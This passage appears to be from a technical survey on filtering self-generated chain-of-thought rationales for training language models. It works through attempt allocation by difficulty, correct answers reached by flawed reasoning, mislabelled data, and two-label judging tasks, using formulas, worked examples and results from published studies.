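*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GVM-RAFT, which trains a model on its own accepted rationales. The method chooses the number of attempts at each problem to make the training updates less noisy.

In their derivation, each problem contributes an average of the updates from its accepted rationales. If n attempts produce about na accepted rationales, the variance of that average is at most about

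G²/(na),

where G is the typical size of the update from one accepted rationale. Hard problems have few accepted rationales, so their averages are noisy. With a fixed total number of attempts, the researchers minimise the sum of G²/(na) over all problems.

One more attempt at a problem reduces its term by about G²/(n²a). At the best allocation this saving must be equal for all problems, since otherwise moving an attempt from one problem to another would lower the total. So n²a/G² is the same everywhere, and

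n is proportional to G/√a.

If updates are equally large, a problem with a 1% acceptance rate gets ten times as many attempts as one with a 100% acceptance rate. It would need a hundred times as many to produce the same number of accepted rationales.

This formula would still pour attempts into problems that the model can't solve or whose recorded answers are wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore multiplied each problem's term by 1/(1 + α/a^β), which is close to 1 for most problems and close to 0 when a is tiny. The solution becomes

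n proportional to G/√(a + α/a^(β − 1)).

They set α to 0.001 and β to 2. Among problems with equal G, the number of attempts rises as the acceptance rate falls to about 3%, then drops as the rate falls further. A problem whose answers are accepted 0.1% of the time gets as few attempts as one whose answers are always accepted.

For one problem of each kind in the invented dataset and a total of 30 attempts, the formula assigns about 5, 8 and 17 attempts. The expected numbers of accepted rationales are 4.3, 2.5 and 0.3, so the hard problem's share rises from 2% to about 5%, which is still much less than Uniform would give it. But the derivation averages within each problem before adding problems together, so a hard problem can have the same weight as an easy one with fewer rationales.

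Researchers don't know a or G in advance, so they estimate them from 8 to 32 pilot attempts by the model at each problem, then recalculate the allocation as the model improves. The pilot can wrongly exclude the hardest problems. If a problem has a 2% acceptance rate, 8 pilot attempts will all fail 85% of the time. Its estimated acceptance rate is then zero, so the formula allocates nothing to it.

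On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GVM-RAFT reached an average accuracy of 39.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for the same method with the same number of attempts on every problem. It also converged two to four times faster in training updates. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the final accuracy was almost the same, at 49.1% for both.

Several later methods for reinforcement learning favour problems of middling difficulty instead. The algorithms they build on compare a model's attempts at the same problem with each other, so a problem provides no training signal if its attempts all pass or all fail. If a is the acceptance rate, a pass-or-fail reward has variance a(1 − a), which is largest at 50%. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts each problem's success rate from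 recent attempts and divides the sampling budget accordingly. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses a short pilot and continues only with problems in a chosen range, including hard ones that the model occasionally solves. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops sampling a problem as soon as its attempts look likely to all pass or all fail, and reports a saving of about 22%. Developers collecting data for fine-tuning have less reason to stop so early, since a single accepted rationale is already a usable training example.

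### What "difficulty" measures

In all of these methods, a difficult problem is one that a particular model often gets wrong. Tong and colleagues defined difficulty as the fraction of responses that are wrong, which estimates 1 − a for their teacher, prompt and settings. They limited each response to 2,048 tokens, so a problem that needs a longer solution could count as difficult for that reason alone.

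A different teacher would rank the problems differently. The French company Mistral trained a stronger model to do the final grading of the problem set for its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), because it expected the weaker model to wrongly discard many hard problems as unsolvable.

Even for one model, repeated failure doesn't prove that a problem is beyond it. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that small open models had failed six times in a row. They gave each model six more tries, always choosing the most likely token, and slightly altered its internal state on five of those tries. The models solved between 10% and 23% of the problems, although altering a model's internal state makes it a slightly different model. More ordinary attempts might also have solved some of these problems, since a model with a 20% acceptance rate on a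 problem fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time.

The problems that Zhou and colleagues recovered often had two reasonable readings. One was to count the ways to arrange coloured plates around a circular table so that the two green ones don't touch. The recorded answer, 588, is based on treating plates of the same colour as identical. A model that treats every plate as distinct gets a much larger number, and a program that compares answers marks it wrong.

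A problem with a wrong label or a faulty check can look like a hard problem, because correct solutions to it are rejected. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited a collection of software tasks and found tests that reject correct solutions in 74% of the tasks their model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The rate may be much lower for mathematics with numerical answers, since hidden software tests can require details that the task never mentions.

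These findings make it harder to decide what to do with unsolved problems. DART-Math devotes most of its effort to the problems with the lowest acceptance rates, while other developers discard the unsolved ones. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first removed every problem that a small model solved at least once in four attempts, which also counters the bias towards easy problems and left 815,300. It then removed those that a stronger model failed in all five attempts, on the grounds that they were too difficult or ambiguous, and kept 459,600. A problem with a 10% acceptance rate would still be removed 59% of the time. *Magistral* allowed 16 attempts before dropping an unsolved problem. It also dropped problems on which most attempts agreed on an answer other than the recorded one, which is more direct evidence of a wrong label than failure alone.

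### More attempts don't make the reasoning sounder

Suppose 0.5% of a teacher's attempts at a hard problem reach the gold label by sound reasoning, and 1.5% reach it by luck or by errors that cancel out, so 2% are accepted. Ten attempts will probably produce no accepted rationales, while a thousand will produce about 20, of which about 15 are false positives. The extra attempts raise coverage from 18% to nearly 100%, but three quarters of the accepted rationales are still unsound, as in the sticker example. If the teacher can't solve the problem at all, every accepted rationale is a false positive. Giving hard problems more examples, as DART-Math does, also gives their false positives more weight in training.

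Tong and colleagues acknowledged that false positives are possible but didn't check the reasoning in their datasets. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 to 1,024 solutions per problem from a hard mathematics competition and had to exclude some solutions that reached the right answer through an invalid derivation. How much more common false positives become as problems get harder probably depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' software tasks, 19% to 36% of the solutions that passed were wrong, whether the model solved a task rarely or every time.

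## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

False positives, rationales that reach the correct answer by wrong or missing reasoning, were rare in the small sample that Wei and colleagues read in 2022. Later studies found far higher rates, especially on multiple-choice questions and hard problems.

### Ways to be right by accident

The lucky guess below is an invented example. The other examples are simplified from the work of Zelikman and colleagues and from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

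| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Lucky guess | A model can't work out a question and happens to pick the right option |
| Errors that cancel | A probability should be 7/22 and the model gets 9/20, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Skipped step | The answer must be a place where people gain knowledge, so it is "meeting" |
| Surface cue | The question asks what a dog is barking up, so the answer is "tree" |
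| Restated question | Learning about science brings increased knowledge because it would increase knowledge |

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues listed fallacious rationales that accompanied correct answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. The rationale for the answer "tree" stated that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but irrelevant. The model may have relied on a familiar phrase, but this is only a guess, because the text doesn't show where the answer came from.

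Studies define unsound reasoning differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its judge model to count a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and lists skipped steps as a flaw. Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore mistakes that the model later corrects, since these are part of finding the answer. Rates of unsound reasoning from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

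### What share of accepted rationales is sound

Suppose the teacher reasons soundly on a share s of its attempts at a problem, and sound reasoning always reaches the gold label, which requires the label to be right. The remaining 1 − s of attempts are unsound, but a share g of those reach the gold label anyway. The acceptance rate is then

a = s + (1 − s)g,

and the share of accepted rationales that are sound is

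s / (s + (1 − s)g).

The table applies this to a problem that the teacher reasons through soundly 20% of the time and to a harder one where it does so 2% of the time.

| Answer format | g | Acceptance rate, s = 0.2 | Sound, s = 0.2 | Sound, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 60% | 33% | 4% |
| Five options | 20% | 36% | 56% | 9% |
| Open answer, guessed once in a hundred | 1% | 21% | 96% | 67% |

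The two-option problem has the highest acceptance rate and the largest share of unsound rationales among those accepted. Let s be the probability that a rationale is sound before filtering, and g the probability that an unsound rationale reaches the correct answer. Filtering raises the odds that a rationale is sound from s/(1 − s) to s/((1 − s)g). This multiplies the odds by 1/g, which is 100 for the open answer but only 2 for two options.

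Surface cues can raise g, the rate at which unsound rationales reach the correct answer, above the rate of blind guessing. Zelikman and colleagues used five-option questions, on which simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question were right about 30% of the time. If s, the share of rationales that are sound before filtering, is 20%, raising g from 20% to 30% lowers the sound share after filtering from 56% to 45%. If the teacher has seen the correct answer, g is close to 100% and the filter removes almost nothing.

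Zelikman and colleagues also sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to get more training examples. This produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than models trained on the usual low-temperature rationales. On addition problems, the models' written working gradually became nonsensical. However, these 2022 experiments used a 6-billion-parameter model that could hardly add two-digit numbers before training. Singh and colleagues later improved much stronger models by training them on their own samples at 0.7, so the harm probably depends on how often the model reasons soundly at the higher temperature.

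### How common false positives are

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge mathematics solutions in which three other models had reached the correct answer. The judge found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of these solutions. The flaws were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, as the formula predicts when s is small.

They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, on two AIME math competitions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Combining the model's accuracy with the share of its correct-answer solutions that the judge found flawed gives a rough estimate of g.

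| Test | Accuracy | Flawed share of correct solutions | Estimated g | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 15.5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 10.9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 45.7% | 32% | 25% |

People who read 20 solutions with correct answers from each test found flawed reasoning in 4, 1 and 10 of them, close to the judge's rates. Flawed solutions are clearly more common on multiple choice. But even on AIME, flawed reasoning reached the right answer dozens of times as often as blind guessing would. Some of these solutions presumably contain a small mistake that didn't affect the answer, and in others the model may have been able to give the answer without the reasoning.

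Mang and colleagues studied the errors in such solutions. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read four solutions to each of 170 problems, generated by a 4-billion-parameter model that had also been trained on final answers. They sorted the false positives into six types.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
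| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing three values of n and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct answer after a derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral when it happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

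A student that learns to cancel digits will usually get the wrong answer, so that error is likely to do more harm in training than forgetting to rule out zero, which usually leaves the answer correct.

In the study's comparison of human and automatic judgements, people marked 152 of this model's 403 solutions with correct answers (38%) as false positives, meaning the reasoning was wrong. For this model and a second one combined, the rate was 14% on MATH problems, 41% to 45% on two harder competitions and 53% on olympiad problems.

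Stronger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer they had seen from the small model was a false positive, and gave them to leading models of September 2025. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. Rates on ordinary problems should be lower, since these were chosen for being prone to false positives. Some of o4-mini's answers were also too terse to judge.

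### Miracle steps

In one miracle step, a model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and then wrote the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the small model answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. For AIME, 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time.

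The correct answer appeared among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers during its original training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. A model may also have a rough sense of how large an answer should be.

If memorisation is the cause, an open answer format gives less protection than the formula suggests. For a problem whose answer the teacher remembers, g could be close to 1 however many answers are possible. Many gold labels come from published exams and competitions, whose problems the teacher is most likely to have seen.

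### Errors in distilled rationales

Most of these measurements come from models' answers to test questions. Audits of the rationales in published training sets are hard to find. The closest may be *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote rationales for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, was trained on them. The student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4% when the most common of 64 answers counted as its answer. But a judge model found factual errors in 50.3% of the student's reasoning steps, up from 30.6% before training. It found errors in 17.3% of the teacher's steps.

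Even on 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, the error rate in its rationales rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If developers used this student as the next teacher, an answer filter would accept all of those rationales.

A clinical expert then checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before training, 40.7% of its steps after training and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. The judge had ranked the three in the same order but put the teacher's error rate much higher, at 17.3%. The difference matters for training data because, if steps fail independently, 16% of seven-step rationales would contain at least one error at the expert's rate, compared with 74% at the judge's.

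Distillation doesn't always have this effect. Training improved the reasoning steps of Mistral-7B, a weaker student. In 2022, 20 crowdworkers compared rationales that Zelikman and colleagues' model wrote before and after training, for questions it answered correctly both times. They were 30% more likely to rank the later rationales higher. But they were judging how well each rationale justified the answer, and readers can find a fluent rationale convincing even when it contains false claims.

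### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers can have another model check each accepted rationale and discard those it marks as flawed. Mang and colleagues' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators gives a rough idea of how well this could work. Among solutions with correct answers, the annotators judged the reasoning sound in 555 and unsound in 304. Gemini passed 462 of the sound solutions and only 9 of the unsound ones. Keeping only the solutions that Gemini passed would raise the share with sound reasoning from 65% to 98%, but would also discard 17% of the sound solutions.

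Smaller models tend to be too strict when judging reasoning. On a test set built by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Some judges objected to trivial details such as unsimplified fractions. Training the Qwen model to locate the first error cut the share of wrong flags to 12.5%, while it still caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions. A judge trained on filtered rationales may learn to accept flawed ones that passed the filter because their answers were correct.

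*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examines wrong flags more closely. The researchers read the first step that a 7-billion-parameter evaluator had flagged as an error in each of 90 solutions with correct answers.

| What the flagged step contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A real error that the solution never corrected | 35.6% |
| A real error that the solution corrected later | 8.9% |
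| Sound reasoning | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 18.9% |
| A fragment left by splitting the text in the wrong place | 13.3% |

Only 44.4% of the flagged steps contained real errors. For example, a solution that had to find the line through the two points where two circles meet wrongly stated that the origin wasn't one of those points, but still reached the correct answer. The sample contains only flagged solutions, so it can't be used to estimate how common false positives are overall. But a filter based on this evaluator would have discarded more sound solutions than flawed ones, at least among these 90 solutions.

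Evaluators are better at finding errors when they judge each step separately. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.5 out of 100 at finding the first error in a solution when it judged all the steps together, 78.6 when it judged them one at a time, and 82.8 when it also took a majority vote over repeated judgements. Judging steps separately requires at least one model call per step. Using the same model's step-by-step scores to pick one of eight solutions, without knowing the correct answer, raised average accuracy from 38.2% to 50.3%. Picking by its verdict on the whole solution did slightly better, at 51.1%, and combining the two methods reached 52.0%.

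### Training against flawed reasoning

The clearest evidence that removing false positives helps a model comes from reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues gave correct solutions a reward of 1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and gave wrong answers −1. Compared with ordinary training on final answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 51.0% to 53.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. The share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond.

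When Ding and colleagues treated false positives the same as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up ahead of ordinary training. They think flawed solutions help a model that can't yet produce sound ones. They also tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error, and the model learned to leave out uncertain steps. A developer who ranks rationales for fine-tuning by such a score could favor ones that skip the hard parts.

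Mang and colleagues used rubrics instead. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, designed to accept any valid method, and a small model learned to score solutions against it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with these scores as its reward. In 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model found at least one correct solution that Gemini also judged sound for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for a model trained on final answers alone. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

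The human annotations show a smaller improvement. The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 for the other model, but they produced almost the same number of false positives (153 and 152). The count of miracle steps also excluded solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, some of which are unsound. In a separate test of the small scoring model, 17.6% of the solutions it gave ten out of ten were false positives. A rubric filter on training data would presumably let through a similar share.

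Another approach is to compare several rationales for the same problem. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) keeps steps that many rationales share and drops rare ones, on the assumption that most rationales won't contain the same error. It can also restore a step that one rationale skipped but others include. Ding and colleagues applied a similar idea to their judge's training data, keeping a solution only if three separate readings put the first error in the same place.

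Selecting rationales that agree with each other can't remove an error that most of them share. One problem from Mang and colleagues places the points D, E, C and F on a line without giving their order. All four leading models overlooked the other possible orders, so comparing their solutions wouldn't have revealed the omission.

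## Tasks with few labels, and labels that are wrong

Many tasks have only two or three possible labels. For example, a judge model picks the better of two responses, a verifier marks each step of a solution correct or incorrect, and a moderation model classifies a message as safe or unsafe. If a teacher chose between two labels by flipping a coin and then made up a reason for the result, it would match the correct label at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and considered filtering them out an open problem.

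### What retrying does when there are two labels

Suppose half the items in a two-label dataset are easy and half are hard. The teacher reasons soundly on 95% of attempts at the easy items and 20% of attempts at the hard ones. It always reaches the gold label when its reasoning is sound, and reaches it half the time when its reasoning is unsound.

| Result of one attempt | Easy item | Hard item |
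|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | 95% | 20% |
| Unsound, accepted | 2.5% | 40% |
| Unsound, rejected | 2.5% | 40% |

With one attempt per item, the unsound share of the accepted rationales is (2.5 + 40)/(97.5 + 60), or about 27%. If the developers retry each item until an attempt matches the label, every item contributes exactly one rationale. About 3% of the rationales for easy items and 67% of those for hard items are then unsound, for an average of 35%.

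Retrying leaves each item's mix of sound and unsound rationales unchanged but raises the hard items' share of the dataset from 38% to 50%. Most of the increase in unsound rationales comes from the first few retries, since a cap of two attempts already gives 32% unsound rationales and a cap of four gives 34%. The effect is much smaller when the answer is hard to guess.

| Possible answers | Unsound, one attempt | Unsound, retrying until a match |
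|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 27% | 35% |
| Three labels | 20% | 29% |
| Open answer, guessed once in a hundred | 0.7% | 1.9% |

With two labels, developers can roughly estimate the damage from the acceptance rate a. If unsound attempts are coin flips, the earlier formula for a implies that 2a − 1 of all attempts are sound. The sound share of the accepted rationales is then

(2a − 1)/a = 2 − 1/a.

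If an item has a 90% acceptance rate, about 89% of its accepted rationales are sound. At a 60% acceptance rate, the share falls to 33%. These estimates are too high if the teacher can exploit a surface cue. A cue that picks the right label 70% of the time produces a 70% acceptance rate with no sound reasoning, but the formula estimates that 57% of the accepted rationales are sound.

### When the recorded label is wrong

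Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-label dataset are wrong, and the teacher finds the true answer on 90% of attempts at any item. The teacher can match a wrong label only by making a mistake, which it does on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correctly labelled items accepted | Mislabelled items accepted | Wrong labels among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 1.0% |
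| 4 | 99.99% | 34% | 1.8% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 4.4% |

Filtering after one attempt per item removes most of the label errors, but allowing 20 attempts lets nearly all of them back in. A second attempt is worthwhile because it recovers most of the correctly labelled items that the first one missed. Few correctly labelled items are left to recover after that, and 78% of the items first accepted between the third and twentieth attempts are mislabelled.

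Training on the bare labels would also have included 5% errors, so the retried dataset has a slightly lower error rate. But each of its wrong labels comes with an argument supporting it. If a harmless message is labeled "unsafe", the teacher has to invent a threat to justify the label, and the student learns to imitate that argument as well as the label.

Open-ended answers protect much better against wrong labels. If the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly over 100 different answers, it matches a given wrong label on only 0.1% of attempts. With twenty attempts per item, the filter accepts about 2% of the mislabelled items, and wrong labels make up 0.1% of the accepted data. This protection fails if the teacher tends to make the same mistake as the person who recorded the label.

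### Judging which response is better

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) tested the filter on a task with two possible labels, choosing the better of two responses. A reward model scores or compares responses, and developers use its judgments to train another model. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 pairs of responses, each with a recorded winner. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote a rationale and picked a winner. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its rationales from the cases where it had picked the recorded winner.

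Fine-tuning did not improve agreement with the recorded preferences on new pairs. With a majority vote over 32 samples, the untrained model agreed with 67.75% of them and the fine-tuned model with 67.4%. By the formula above, an acceptance rate of about two thirds implies that only half of the accepted rationales are sound, which may partly explain the lack of improvement.

Using the failures as well worked much better. The researchers paired rationales that reached the right verdict with rationales that reached the wrong one, and used direct preference optimisation to make the first kind more likely relative to the second. This raised agreement to 73.9%. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, the trained model scored 81.9%, against 77.8% for the untrained model. This is plausibly because coin-flip reasoning is as common among the failures as among the successes, so comparing them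 partly cancels it out. Sound reasoning appears only among the successes, at least when the labels are right.

In one example from the paper, a user asks for two ocean animals. One response names two, and the other names three in a longer sentence. The untrained judge chose the longer response for its detail, while the judge trained on successes and failures took into account that the user had asked for two. More detailed responses presumably win many comparisons, so a rationale that merely praises detail will often pass a two-way filter.

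A stronger teacher did not reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, the first round of accepted rationales came from either the small model itself, a larger Llama model, or GPT-4. In the two later rounds, the small model trained on its own accepted rationales.

| Source of first-round rationales | UltraFeedback, first round | UltraFeedback, third round | RewardBench, first round | RewardBench, third round |
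|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 62.9% | 71.7% | 69.6% | 78.3% |

Training on GPT-4's rationales, which had passed the same filter, left the student about five points worse than no training. Later rounds of training on the student's own rationales more than made up for the loss. Mahan and colleagues concluded that it matters whether the rationales resemble what the student would write. The larger Llama model's rationales helped slightly on UltraFeedback, but the student's RewardBench score then fell with each further round.

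The researchers also tried answer-conditioned generation, sometimes called hinted sampling, by telling the teacher which response had won. The resulting student did about as well on UltraFeedback as the one trained on successes and failures, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They again suspected a mismatch with the student's own style. A hint also removes whatever protection the filter gave against bad labels. In the mislabelling example, a teacher that always follows the hint would produce wrong labels 5% of the time on the first attempt.

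### Matching every step

A more detailed label is harder to match by guessing. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called ThinkPRM that gives a verdict on every step of a mathematics solution. Their teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, checked solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. They sampled four rationales for each full or partial solution and kept only those that matched the human label on every step, followed the required format and stayed under 4,096 tokens.

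Khalifa and colleagues stopped at 1,000 rationales, which covered about 8,100 step labels. A solution had 9.5 steps on average, so a verifier that flipped a coin at each step would match all the labels less than once in 700 attempts. But 92% of the labels were "correct", so a verifier that approved every step would match all the labels on every error-free solution. The researchers therefore kept sound and faulty solutions in roughly equal numbers. To match the labels on a faulty solution, the teacher has to identify the step with the error, which is closer to a ten-way choice than a two-way one. It can still pick the right step for a bad reason, and the researchers acknowledge that some spurious rationales may remain.

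A looser filter, tested for comparison, checked only whether a rationale's final verdict on the solution's answer was correct. It kept 128,000 rationales, against 65,000 for the strict filter. If both filters started from the same pool, as seems likely, at least 49% of the rationales that passed the looser filter disagreed with a human label somewhere.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on each set and used it to guide another model's search for solutions. The verifier from the looser filter was substantially worse despite having almost twice as much training data. This is good evidence that passing a two-way check is a poor guide to quality, but it comes from one small model. The strict filter also used human step labels, which are expensive.

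Trained on only the 1,000 strictly filtered rationales, a 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM did better than a conventional verifier trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. At choosing among several attempted solutions, ThinkPRM was ahead by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems, even though its training covered only mathematics. Some of its improvement over the untrained model came from fixing basic failures rather than from better judgement. Before training, many of the models looped, ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and training on the 1,000 rationales mostly fixed this.

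### Labels that come from other models

Human labels for individual reasoning steps are scarce, but developers can turn problems with known answers into judging tasks. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Meituan, collected models' responses to mathematics problems and used reasoning models to label each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 then judged the responses without the reference answer, and *Libra* kept the rationales whose verdicts matched the labels.

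Labels made this way can be very accurate. Three models compared responses with reference answers to label the Libra Bench test set, and they disagreed on only about 0.15% of labels for one group of problems. The 5% error rate in the example above is far too high for this kind of data. But the labels cover only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct.

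The mathematics version of the judge, Libra-RM, was trained on 38,917 judging rationales and 186,731 ordinary worked problems. A general version also used 25,706 rationales that compared two responses, partly based on human preferences. After fine-tuning, the student scored 76.2% on Libra Bench with judging data alone and 77.1% with the worked problems added, compared with 78.8% for the teacher. The student overtook the teacher only after reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 81.7%.

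On Libra Bench, DeepSeek-R1 approved 91% of the correct responses but rejected only 67% of the incorrect ones. If the training data were similar, a single attempt per response would give the student about 57 approvals for every 43 rejections. Retrying until a match would have the advantage of restoring the balance.

The two rates also allow a rough estimate of how many accepted rationales are sound. Suppose the teacher judges both kinds of response soundly at the same rate, and otherwise approves with a fixed probability. To produce these rates, it would have to judge soundly 58% of the time and approve 78% of the remaining responses. About 64% of the accepted rationales that approve a response would then be sound, compared with 86% of those that reject one. The gap arises because a teacher that tends to approve is more likely to be right by accident when it approves than when it rejects.

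A scale with more values doesn't necessarily make guessing harder. In *EQA-RM*, Chen, Tan and Chen (2025) trained a judge for systems that answer questions about rooms from video, such as whether the chairs are tucked under a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the correct answer, scored each response from 0 to 10, and people checked these reference scores. Another model then wrote critiques and scores without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept those whose scores were within a set tolerance of the reference score. If the tolerance were one point either way, a random guess would pass up to 27% of the time, about as often as on a four-option question.

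Chen and colleagues did not train on the critiques that Gemini wrote after seeing the answer, because the answer might have influenced them. They also dropped items on which every attempt passed, because they considered these too easy. Dropping them counters the bias towards easy problems, but it can do harm when the correct answer is easy to guess. In the two-label example, if we sample four attempts per item and keep every one that matches the label, 27% of the rationales we keep are unsound. If we also drop the items that pass all four times, the share rises to 58%, because this removes most of the easy items and few of the hard ones.

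The researchers had only 697 training items and found that fine-tuning on the accepted critiques mainly taught the judge the format. They added reinforcement learning that compared the judge's scores on the original material with its scores after they shuffled the video frames, hid parts of the image or jumbled the reasoning. The finished 2-billion-parameter judge scored 42.5% on their benchmark. With more computation per judgement it reached 61.9%, ahead of larger commercial models such as GPT-4o.

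### Labels that people disagree about

Some questions have more than one defensible answer but only one gold label. One question in the dataset that Zelikman and colleagues used asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the gold label is the train station. The filter rejects a good argument for the airport and keeps an argument for the train station even if it ignores the airport.

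Safety labels can also hide disagreement among reviewers. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call a certain kind of sarcastic message unsafe, and the teacher's attempts split the same way. If the dataset records the majority view, the filter keeps only rationales that conclude the message is unsafe. The student's training data then contains no sign that 40% of reviewers disagreed, or any of the reasons for their view.

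The result is different if one randomly chosen reviewer labels each message. The training set then includes arguments for both sides, attached to different messages. With a single attempt, the teacher and the reviewer agree on "unsafe" for 36% of the messages and on "safe" for 16%, so 69% of the accepted rationales argue for "unsafe". Retrying until the two match returns that share to 60%. Retries therefore preserve real disagreement between reviewers for the same reason they preserve labeling mistakes.

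Disagreement is common in preference data. Mahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with each other. If a judge model retries until nearly all its verdicts match the labels, it must therefore have written confident arguments for many verdicts that a second expert would reject.

### Fewer retries, agreement and abstention

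The simplest remedy is to cap the number of attempts at one or two. This keeps out most mislabelled items but less of the unsound reasoning, which often passes the filter on the first attempt.

Developers can also treat repeated failure as a sign that the label may be wrong. In the mislabelling example, the chance of a wrong label rises from 5% to 32% after one failed attempt, 81% after two and 97% after three. These figures assume that the teacher is equally good at every item. If another 5% of the items have correct labels but are ones the teacher gets wrong 90% of the time, the chance of a wrong label after three failures is only about half, and further attempts won't separate the two groups. A person should check such items before anyone changes the label.

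Mistral's check for wrong labels looks for multiple attempts that give the same answer, different from the label. When a task has only two possible labels, all failed attempts give the same answer, so the check provides no more information than counting failures.

A stricter rule is to accept an item only if most attempts match the label. In the mislabelling example, requiring three matches out of four cuts the share of wrong labels to 0.02%, compared with 1.8% for taking the first match in four attempts, and still keeps 95% of the correctly labelled items. The rule is much worse at catching bad reasoning. In the example with easy and hard items, it lowers the unsound share only from 27% to 23% compared with a single attempt, and it loses more than half of the hard items.

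Another option is to let the teacher abstain when it can't decide. Suppose it abstains on half of its unsound attempts and guesses on the rest. If it retries until its answer matches the label, 26% of the rationales are unsound instead of 35%. If an abstention instead ends the attempts and removes the item, the figure falls to 18%, but half the hard items are lost. Abstaining helps only if the teacher can tell when it is guessing.

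Removing those items also leaves the student with no examples of abstaining. For contested items, developers could instead train on rationales for each label in proportion to the reviewers' votes, or accept rationales that present both sides without choosing. Either approach requires keeping the individual votes, which are missing from a dataset with a single gold label per item.

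## Showing the teacher the answer

If a teacher never solves a problem, more attempts don't help. The common fix is answer-conditioned generation, in which developers show the teacher the correct answer and have it write a rationale. They then delete the answer from the prompt before training, so the example reads as if the teacher had solved the problem unaided.

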